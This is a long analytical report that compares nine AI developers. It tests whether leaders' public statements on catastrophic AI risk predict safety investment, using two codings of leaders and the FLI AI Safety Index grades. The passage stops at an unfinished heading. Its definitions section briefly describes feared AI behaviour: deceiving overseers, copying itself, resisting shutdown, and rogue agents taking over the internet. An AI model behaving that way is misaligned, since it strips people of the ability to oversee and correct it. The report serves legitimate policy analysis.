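# Leaders' Skepticism of Catastrophic AI Risk and Measured Safety Investment at AI Developers

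## The question and the companies compared

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagree in public about whether their technology could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Arthur Mensch, who heads the French company Mistral, called such warnings "mostly distraction tactics" in February 2026, as Le Monde reported in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies on safety. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) (the Index), released in July 2026, ranked Anthropic first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

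Two other companies, xAI and Meta, do not fit the pattern in which leaders who expect disaster invest in preventing it and skeptical leaders do not. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reports that he still named AI among the possible ends of humanity in December 2026. The experts nevertheless gave xAI a failing grade. Meta came fourth, despite a long reputation for skepticism. That reputation is largely due to Yann LeCun, whom Fortune (2026) describes as the former head of its AI efforts and who for years ridiculed talk of AI wiping people out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier, had ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth. Musk's warnings go back more than a decade, so they cannot by themselves explain xAI's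 fall.

Does a leader's public view of catastrophic risk predict what the company does about safety? Legislators, customers and job applicants often hear from chief executives but see very little of their companies' budgets. If what executives say predicts what their companies spend on safety, listening to them is an easy way to judge a company.

### Four terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm. People could cause such harm by misusing a model, for example to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. It could also come from a model's own behaviour. Axios describes the feared case as a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown, and the worst case as AI that improves AI faster than humans can understand or contain. The term excludes many other concerns that people also call AI safety,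 such as privacy and fraud. A leader can dismiss catastrophic risk and still worry about other harms. Mensch, in the same remarks to Le Monde, named AI's massive influence over people as the real near-term risk.

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. FLI picked its nine companies using a public leaderboard, Arena, as it stood on 11 April 2026, evidence that each was still investing in new models, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one entry. The nine are not all equally close to the frontier. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but FLI kept it for one more edition. Mistral is the only European company of the nine, and its chief executive, Mensch, grants that the American laboratories are ahead, though Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, quotes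 him calling their lead "not extremely large". These differences matter for any comparison because a company whose models trail the best has fewer dangerous capabilities to test for and less reason to spend on containing them.

Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can run and alter the model. The alternative is to keep the parameters on the company's own computers and let customers send prompts and receive answers. Fortune (2025) gives Mistral as an example of a company that lets users download its model, and OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that sell access. The choice affects what safety work a company can do. A company that sells access can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw a model. Once a company has released the weights, it can do none of this with copies that others have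 downloaded, and a user with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Mistral's first model, released in 2023, would give instructions for making a bomb, which rival products from Meta, OpenAI and Google would not. Mensch told Sifted that this "was not a mistake" and compared the company's models to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. A typical rule might require staff to test, before release, whether a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. If it does, the company holds the model back until specified safeguards are in place. How well the rule works depends on the threshold for "real help", which has to be measurable, and on the person with authority to stop a launch.

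### The nine companies

- Anthropic, in the United States, makes the Claude models and in September 2026 was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios.
- OpenAI, also American, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, under its chief executive Sam Altman.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis, and makes the Gemini models.
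- Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds models that now carry the name Muse, and answers to its founder Mark Zuckerberg.
- xAI, Musk's American company, makes the Grok models and has since become SpaceXAI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes.
- Mistral, in Paris, builds AI for industrial firms and governments, with defence at 10 to 15% of revenue according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026).
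- DeepSeek, in China, publishes open-weight models and brought out its V4 model after FLI had settled its list.
- Zhipu, a Chinese developer that now trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and was the only Chinese company to answer FLI's survey.
- Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese retail group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models.

The grades describe these companies as of 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes newer models that OpenAI, xAI and Meta had each released by 21 July. At the start of December, FLI's home page still listed the summer edition as the latest, so assessing what the companies did in the second half of the year requires other evidence.

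### Inputs, practices and outcomes

"Doing more for safety" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about which companies are responsible comes from mixing them up.

Safety investment covers the staff, money and computing power that a company devotes to reducing harm from its models, and also the business it gives up. OpenAI gave up business in September 2026 when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Constantin reports had not met the company's safety standards. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

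Practices are what a company does with its inputs: the tests it runs before release, the rules it writes and the findings it discloses. Outcomes are the results for everyone else: models that refuse to help with a weapon, agents that keep to their assigned tasks, and fewer incidents.

A company that is strong on safety inputs, practices or outcomes may be weak on the others. One company could employ a hundred safety researchers who publish nothing, leaving an outside grader little to assess. Another could publish an impressive safety framework that two lawyers wrote in a month. A third could fund good safety training for its models, which then score well on refusal tests, but have no plan for a model that escapes control.

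Scorecards mostly measure practices. The Index has 37 indicators in six domains, and only the nine under "Current Harms" are meant to measure outcomes, mainly through benchmark results and incident records. Some of those nine also concern practices, such as whether a company watermarks its models' output. None of the 37 measures the number of safety staff or the safety budget. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies and assesses only what they disclose.

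The companies' order can change with the choice of measure. Meta, fourth overall, got a D- for current harms, while Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, which rank below it overall, each got a C-. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in use. Buyers who want to know that need something closer to the index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including one that tries to overcome the refusals. The index measures a real outcome, but only a small part of what worries a leader like Amodei, because a model can refuse every request for bomb recipes and still misbehave when it works unsupervised.

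The Index is also an imperfect test of whether leaders' views matter, because one of its 37 indicators measures whether company leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk. A leader who warns of it earns the company some credit regardless of its hiring or testing, so part of any match between leaders' words and company grades is built into the scoring. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, so nobody outside the panel can say exactly how much this one counted. FLI also has its own position on catastrophic risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on the issue and that several panel members share its concerns.

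### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that companies whose leaders publicly say AI poses catastrophic risk ("warning leaders") invest more in safety than companies whose leaders publicly dismiss or play down that risk ("skeptical leaders"). It makes no firm prediction about companies whose leaders have no clear public position ("silent leaders"). The expected reason for the difference is that chief executives approve budgets, choose whom to hire and decide whether a worrying test result delays a launch, and someone who thinks the danger is real should make these decisions differently.

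The hypothesis concerns leaders' public statements, because their private beliefs can't be observed and may differ. Mensch told CNBC, in remarks that Constantin reports, that the American safety debate has been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors. On that view, warnings are a substitute for safety work. FLI's reviewers, from the opposite side of the argument, similarly found that leaders' messages about safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct. Causation might also run the other way, if having many safety researchers at a company influences what its chief executive says.

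Evidence for the hypothesis would be a difference in safety investment between companies whose leaders warn of catastrophic AI risk and otherwise similar companies whose leaders are skeptical of it. Stronger evidence would be a company that changed its safety spending after it got a new leader, or after its leader changed his or her mind about the risk, while its legal and commercial position stayed the same.

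A different explanation is that companies do what the law requires where they operate. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the European Union has its AI Act and an accompanying voluntary code of practice, and China has binding national rules. Pressure on developers is also growing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If this explanation is right, companies under the same rules should behave similarly whatever their leaders think, and new tests and documents should appear shortly before legal deadlines. Wide differences between companies in the same country would be evidence against it.

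A company's business model may also explain its grade. Mistral responded to its F by saying that the Index penalises open-source developers. The company told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the controls they need. Mensch has made the same argument about defence customers, telling AFP that deployment choices "are not our business". If business model explains the grades, developers that release open weights should mostly get the lowest grades even when their leaders warn of disaster, and a company's grade should rise if it stops releasing weights.

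This explanation has two versions, and each needs its own evidence. Open-weight developers may do less safety work, or they may do as much in ways that graders miss. Measuring outcomes would help distinguish the two, provided the tests cover the released model as anyone who downloads it could run it, including with any changes they could make.

Differences in safety investment could easily be due to company size rather than leaders' skepticism. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs roughly the same whether ten thousand or a hundred million people use it, and a rich company can more easily afford the specialists. If size is the explanation, safety investment should rise with revenue or headcount regardless of what leaders say. But total investment rises with size almost by definition, so a leader's priorities should show up in the share of resources devoted to safety. For example,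 a company with 100 safety staff out of 5,000 has five times as many as a company with 20 out of 500, but it devotes 2% of its people to safety while the smaller company devotes 4%.

With only nine companies, these explanations are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's leader warns of catastrophe, but the company is also American, sells access to its models and is very large, so its C+ fits all four explanations equally well. The ideal test would compare two companies alike in country, business model and size whose leaders disagree about catastrophe, but the nine include no such pair.

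The rival explanations do not always compete with the hypothesis. Jurisdiction is a plausible confounder, a factor that influences both leaders' views and safety investment and so can create a false link between them. A founder in Paris hears different arguments from one in San Francisco and also faces different laws. The business model, however, may be a mediator, a factor through which leaders' views affect safety investment. If Mensch releases weights partly because he thinks the danger is small, a comparison that holds the business model fixed removes some of the effect it is meant to measure.

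## Classifying what each company's leaders say about risk

Testing the hypothesis requires classifying the heads of the nine companies as warning, silent or skeptical. With so few companies, reclassifying one leader can change the result, so whoever does the classifying should fix the rules before looking at any safety grades. Otherwise, they could easily use xAI's bad score as a reason to decide that Elon Musk was never really a warning leader.

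### The rules

Each company's label is based on statements by the person who runs the organisation that FLI graded, because that person approves the budgets and launches through which a belief could affect safety. FLI graded Google DeepMind by name, so its label depends on what Demis Hassabis says, not on what Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says. For Meta, which FLI graded as a whole, the relevant person is Mark Zuckerberg rather than Alexandr Wang, who now leads its AI work. The views of founders, chief scientists and parent companies are useful background but do not determine the label.

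A statement counts if it is public, has a date and concerns catastrophic risk. Worries about jobs, elections or corporate power do not count. Neither do predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, because a person can expect it soon and look forward to it. A leader who opposes a slowdown or a law is not necessarily skeptical of the risk. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons and could slip out of human control, but also says that voluntary pauses by the industry would not stop the race.

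Safety frameworks and technical papers do not count toward a company's label, because they are part of what the labels should predict. FLI makes the same exclusion in its indicator of how openly companies discuss extreme risk, which covers company blogs, testimony, leaders' remarks and signed statements. But it does not apply the exclusion consistently, since the first evidence it gives that Meta now pays more attention to catastrophic risk is Meta's revised safety framework.

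The period runs from May 2023, when the heads of several AI companies signed a joint warning, to 3 June 2026, when FLI stopped collecting evidence for its grades. Older remarks help show how long a leader has held a view. Where a leader's remarks conflict, the later ones count more. Remarks made after 3 June cannot have influenced the grades, so they serve only to check the labels.

Leaders who have said nothing about catastrophic risk form a separate group. Merging them with the skeptics would attribute to them opinions they have never expressed, though two larger groups would be easier to compare than three small ones. All the silent leaders also run Chinese companies, so at least half of the merged group would be Chinese, and any difference in safety investment might come from Chinese law or the Chinese market rather than from leaders' views.

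Signatures are harder to classify because, although they are public and dated, the signer may not have written the text and may agree with only part of it. They can reasonably be treated in two ways, so there are two codings. Coding A counts leaders as having warned of the danger only if they have described it in their own words in a dated statement. Coding B also accepts a signature on a public statement about the danger.

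### Two public statements and their signatories

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it as the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. FLI lists other senior signatories at these three companies, including Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. For xAI it lists two co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Musk. It lists nobody from the other five companies.

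In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a much more demanding statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The preamble lists human extinction as one of several concerns, along with economic displacement and the loss of freedom.

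The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then checked eight of the nine companies, all except Mistral, for signatories of the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them a corporate leader. It lists the chief executive of Zhipu, Zhang Peng, and nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. This is a first-hand record because FLI ran the campaign, and FLI's summer 2026 Index repeats it.

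The American executives had little to lose by signing the 2023 statement, which named a priority but committed their companies to nothing specific. Signing the 2025 statement would have meant endorsing a ban on something their companies were trying to build, so the absence of their signatures is weak evidence of whether they think the danger is real. Zhang's signature on the 2025 statement is harder to explain.

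### Amodei, Mensch and Altman

Amodei is the easiest to label. In 2023 he told Congress that AI could enable people to make biological weapons within two or three years. He puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, the most specific figure any of the nine leaders has given, and he has not softened his language since. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of "civilization-level damage" unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. FLI complains that Anthropic's binding commitments weakened while Amodei's warnings sharpened, but this criticism concerns the company's conduct and doesn't affect his label.

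Arthur Mensch of Mistral is almost as easy to classify. In 2024 he told the investor Elad Gil that the discussion of existential risk was "ill defined" and had little scientific evidence behind it, and he extended this criticism to the claim that language models can help people make biological weapons. The same year, he said that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and compared the pursuit of it to a religion. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, reports that Mensch called his American rivals' fascination with AGI "very religious". In February 2026 he used the phrase "distraction tactics" in Le Monde, and by then he was also saying that some large companies exaggerate the danger to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors.

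Altman has changed his tone more than once. In 2015 he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", signed the extinction statement and urged senators to license AI developers. In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

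At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman suggested that people would probably need superintelligence itself to work out how to govern it, which is a relaxed view of a technology that might kill everyone. Yet at the same summit he proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. OpenAI had written three months earlier that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". On this evidence, Altman still belongs among the leaders who warn of catastrophic risk, though a scale with more than three levels would place him some way below Amodei.

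### Google and Meta, where two leaders disagree

Hassabis has often warned about the risks of AI. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world must take them as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 he told Time that the technology could be "terribly destructive". He also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be. Pichai, by contrast, said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be "missing out", and in 2026 he spoke of the digital divide and changes to the workforce. FLI concludes that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and that Google's do not.

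A good argument for using Pichai's words instead is that the chief executive of a parent company can overrule the head of a laboratory on budgets and launch dates, which are the decisions that matter here. Google DeepMind would then move from warning to silent, or perhaps to skeptical if "missing out" counts as playing down the danger.

Hassabis's job title has also changed. FLI lists him as chief executive, but in September Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described him as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. This doesn't affect a comparison with grades from June, but anyone repeating it with later grades would need to check who runs the laboratory by then.

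Meta's Zuckerberg has more mixed views than his reputation suggests. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that concern about biological weapons "makes a lot of sense". But he described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused more on risks it could already see. His main worry was that an untrustworthy government or company would have the strongest AI. FLI names him and LeCun as the strongest opponents of existential-risk concerns at any major company. He counts as a skeptical leader under the rules, but a milder one than Mensch.

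Wang, by contrast, helped write one of the starkest warnings by anyone now at the nine companies, published before he joined Meta. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence potentially "the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb". They warn that a state rushing for dominance could lose control of its AI and endanger every other state, and they propose that governments deter such a rush by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Wang's later remarks, as quoted by FLI, are tamer. In one, he gave a commercial reason for building AI responsibly, that people would not "hire" Meta's personal AI otherwise.

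Any rule should treat Google and Meta the same way. If heads of laboratories count, both companies have leaders who warn about catastrophic risk, provided that Wang still holds the views he published in March 2025. If only chief executives of parent companies count, neither does. Both codings use Hassabis for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta, which is consistent only because FLI graded Google's laboratory by itself and Meta as a whole. That is a fairly weak reason for a choice that affects the result, since Meta came fourth in the Index and moving it into the warning group would strengthen the case for the hypothesis.

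### Musk and xAI

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in September 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, and in 2024 put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. In spring 2026, he told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". This testimony also supported his case against a competitor, but it was consistent with his statements since 2014.

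Some of his other remarks sound more like resignation. In 2025 he said that AI, not humans, would be in charge in the long run. Under the classification rules, that is a prediction and is not counted, although most people would say it describes a lasting loss of control.

xAI itself is a different matter. FLI finds that the company's own communications do not discuss extreme risks at all. A coder could reasonably require the leader and the company to agree before calling either of them warning, and xAI would then drop out of the group. But this is the change that should arouse most suspicion, because it removes the worst-scoring warning company from the comparison and so makes the hypothesis look better. The hypothesis concerns what leaders say, and Musk has said it clearly.

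### The Chinese companies

Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. Reuters reported in January 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to engage with the media without approval, so his silence may not be his own choice. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. He was talking about the end of human work, and he does not run the company, so his remarks do not affect DeepSeek's label. Alibaba Cloud also counts as silent, because FLI finds that its leaders rarely mention extreme risk.

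In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American nonprofit, collected such remarks to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection is one-sided. Even so, Xi's speech makes it hard to argue that Chinese executives are silent out of loyalty to an official view that the danger is imaginary. It also means that a Chinese executive who warns of the danger is not defying the government.

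The two codings differ only on Zhipu. Its corporate communications do not mention extreme risks, which could place it with the skeptics or the silent, but Zhang signed the October 2025 statement. The website of *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also lists him as a signatory of the statement from its Beijing meeting. FLI adds that Zhang and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks, but it gives no quotation or date.

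Zhang's own remarks are less alarming. In September 2025, the month before the superintelligence statement, he said that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects, and he called the concept too vague to put a date on, according to The Express Tribune's *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). When a Chinese podcaster asked whether he would rather run a company that achieves AGI or a very profitable one, he chose AGI without hesitation, according to TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026).

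These positions are compatible, because someone can want AI that matches people and still oppose building AI that far exceeds them until it is safe. Amodei and Altman also warn about a technology they are racing to build. Zhipu's plans since then also combine safety work with ambitious AI development. In an internal letter of July 2026, Tang listed "extreme safety governance" and "fully self-training" among four technical priorities, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). "Fully self-training" sounds close to the self-improving AI that worries many of the American leaders.

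The case for calling Zhang a warning leader is therefore decent but incomplete. Signing two statements looks deliberate, and supporting a ban on superintelligence goes further than anything the American chief executives had signed. But the case still lacks a dated passage in which Zhang himself says what could go wrong and how badly.

### A check from September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that AI models should be developed more slowly and said that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly backed him within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier, and said in an interview released the same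 day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Altman later said that he expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be, and that the delay would be worthwhile. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", a very different tone from the one he took in 2025.

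Zuckerberg declined to join them. He wrote that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if they do not, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, without calling on everyone else to do the same first. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places him closer to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that ten days later he still opposed an industrywide slowdown but accepted that individual companies might pause over safety concerns.

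All four leaders whom both codings count as warning thus took the same side, and Zuckerberg, the skeptical leader of the other big American developer, took the opposite one. The labels rest on earlier statements, so this is some evidence that they capture a real difference, but not strong evidence. Supporting a slowdown is a view about policy, and Zuckerberg's reply contains at least one concession to the people who worry. He argued that companies should spend most of their computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself, because doing so is among the best ways to develop the technology safely. He evidently thinks such a race has dangers. His label depends mainly on an interview that was two years old when FLI closed its evidence, and it is the least secure of those that both codings share.

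### Whether statements reveal beliefs

Chief executives speak to people who can help or harm their companies. A warning may persuade legislators to write rules that a rich company can afford to follow but a small one cannot, as Mensch alleges. It may attract researchers who would refuse to work for a company that ignored the danger. It may also impress investors by implying that the company's product is powerful. Amodei, for example, warns of the risks and also says he is 90 to 95% certain that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

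The September statements drew the same suspicion. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Berkowitz suggests the motive may have been more defensive. With elections near and legislators eager to act, publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

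Dismissing the danger can be just as profitable as warning about it. Mistral sells models that customers run and alter themselves, and strict rules about catastrophic misuse would threaten that business. Mensch may be right that fear serves his competitors, but Mistral benefits when people worry less. Meta spends heavily on AI for consumers, who may not want to hear that it could kill them.

Timing helps a little in telling belief from salesmanship. Musk's 2014 warning came nine years before he founded xAI, and Altman published an essay on why people should fear machine intelligence in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Neither had an AI company of his own to promote at the time, so both were probably sincere then, though this doesn't show what they believe now. The same reasoning applies less well to Wang, who led the AI data company Scale AI when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.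 The paper treats AI as a matter of national security, which made it of obvious interest to the American military, one of Scale's customers.

The classification has to rely on what leaders say, even though saying it may require no sacrifice. Some leaders have backed their words with action. Altman's decision to postpone a stock-market listing looks like a real sacrifice, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But delays and audits are themselves forms of safety investment or safety practice. If a coder required them before calling a leader sincere, the leaders classified as sincere would be certain to run safer companies, and the test would be worthless.

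The effect of insincere statements depends on which companies make them. If insincerity is spread evenly among the companies, it puts some of them in the wrong group and makes any real link between belief and investment look weaker than it is. If companies that invest in safety also talk about danger to get credit for the investment, the link looks stronger than it is. If the companies that neglect safety talk about danger most loudly, the link could seem to disappear or reverse. We can still test whether public statements predict safety investment, but the result can show only a limited amount about the effect of private beliefs.

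### The two codings

| Company | Leader | Main evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Coding A | Coding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Signed the 2023 extinction statement; puts catastrophe at about 25% | Warning | Warning |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Signed the 2023 statement; "lights out for all of us" (2023); softer from 2025 | Warning | Warning |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Signed the 2023 statement; AI could be "terribly destructive" (2025) | Warning | Warning |
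| xAI | Elon Musk | 10 to 20% chance that AI goes bad (2024); "could kill us all" (2026) | Warning | Warning |
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng | Signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement and an earlier one in Beijing | Silent | Warning |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Rarely speaks in public | Silent | Silent |
| Alibaba Cloud | Company leadership | Rarely discusses extreme risk | Silent | Silent |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Deception among "longer-term theoretical risks" (2024) | Skeptical | Skeptical |
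| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | "Little scientific evidence" (2024); "distraction tactics" (2026) | Skeptical | Skeptical |

Coding A classifies four leaders as warning, three as silent and two as skeptical. Coding B classifies five as warning, two as silent and two as skeptical. Under Coding A, every warning company is American or has an American parent, and Meta is the only American company outside the group, so comparing warning companies with the rest is nearly the same as comparing American companies with foreign ones. Coding B includes one Chinese company in the warning group, which makes it a little easier to separate leaders' views from the country they work in. Coding B is therefore more useful, but its usefulness is not evidence that Zhang is more worried than his own words suggest.

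## Reading the AI Safety Index and checking it against other scorecards

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of what the companies do, in addition to the classification of their leaders. The AI Safety Index is the most detailed public measure, but its grades are the judgments of a small panel, so anyone using the ranking needs to know how the panel reaches them.

### How FLI makes a grade

FLI collects facts about each company under the 37 indicators, which it sorts into six domains:

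- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers tests of current models for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
- Current Harms (nine) covers benchmark results, safeguards, incidents and military work.
- Safety Frameworks (four) covers how a company's framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans, monitoring and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people.
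- Governance and Accountability (four) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, and public positions on risk and regulation.

Most of the evidence is public, such as technical documents, research papers, interviews, testimony and news reports. In April 2026 FLI also sent each company a 35-question survey asking for information that companies rarely publish, such as how they guard against risks from models used only by their own staff. On 3 June it gave all the evidence to seven volunteer reviewers, who were machine-learning professors and governance specialists.

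Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using written standards. In Safety Frameworks, for example, a C means that the company outlines risks and countermeasures but doesn't give clear thresholds or specify who makes decisions. The standards are absolute, so all nine companies could in principle earn an A. Because FLI set no weights within a domain, a reviewer could base the grade on a single indicator.

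FLI then converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts it. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

The six domains count equally, so an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weight the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four in Governance and Accountability makes up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing makes up less than 2%. The openness of a company's whistleblowing policy would then affect its score more than twice as much as its record of reporting serious incidents to governments.

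FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. If one of four reviewers grading a domain raises a company's grade by a full letter, the domain score rises by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, four times the gap between the companies in fifth and sixth place.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
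|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
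| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

These grades come from FLI's table. The accompanying text differs in two places. It gives OpenAI a C+ overall, and it puts the highest grade in Existential Safety at C-, while the highest in the table is a D+. The table is the better guide because its overall letters follow a consistent rule. A company appears to get a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, Anthropic gets a C+ because its 2.66 is below the 2.7 needed for a B-, and xAI gets an F because it is 0.05 short of a D-. The numbers are safer to use than the letters because such small differences can change a company's letter.

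The top three companies stand out most clearly in Risk Assessment. They document their tests and run some of them on versions of a model trained not to refuse, so that refusals cannot hide its capabilities. They also bring in outside testers. xAI published no results on whether its model can do AI research. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the flagship model that FLI assessed. Almost none had truly independent experts check their safety evaluations.

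Grades in other domains depend more on events. Reviewers failed xAI in Current Harms over reports that people used Grok to produce child sexual abuse material and fake nudes, including of minors. They lowered Meta's grade in the same domain for its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury verdict. They also lowered its Governance grade because it enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

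An average grade can hide a serious problem. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic, which got the best overall grade, also faces questions about whether its technology helped the American military target a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. Reviewers criticised the company's military work but still gave it a B- in Current Harms, the best grade of the nine companies. According to FLI, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case, although xAI and Mistral also seek defence work.

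### How much of the score is belief

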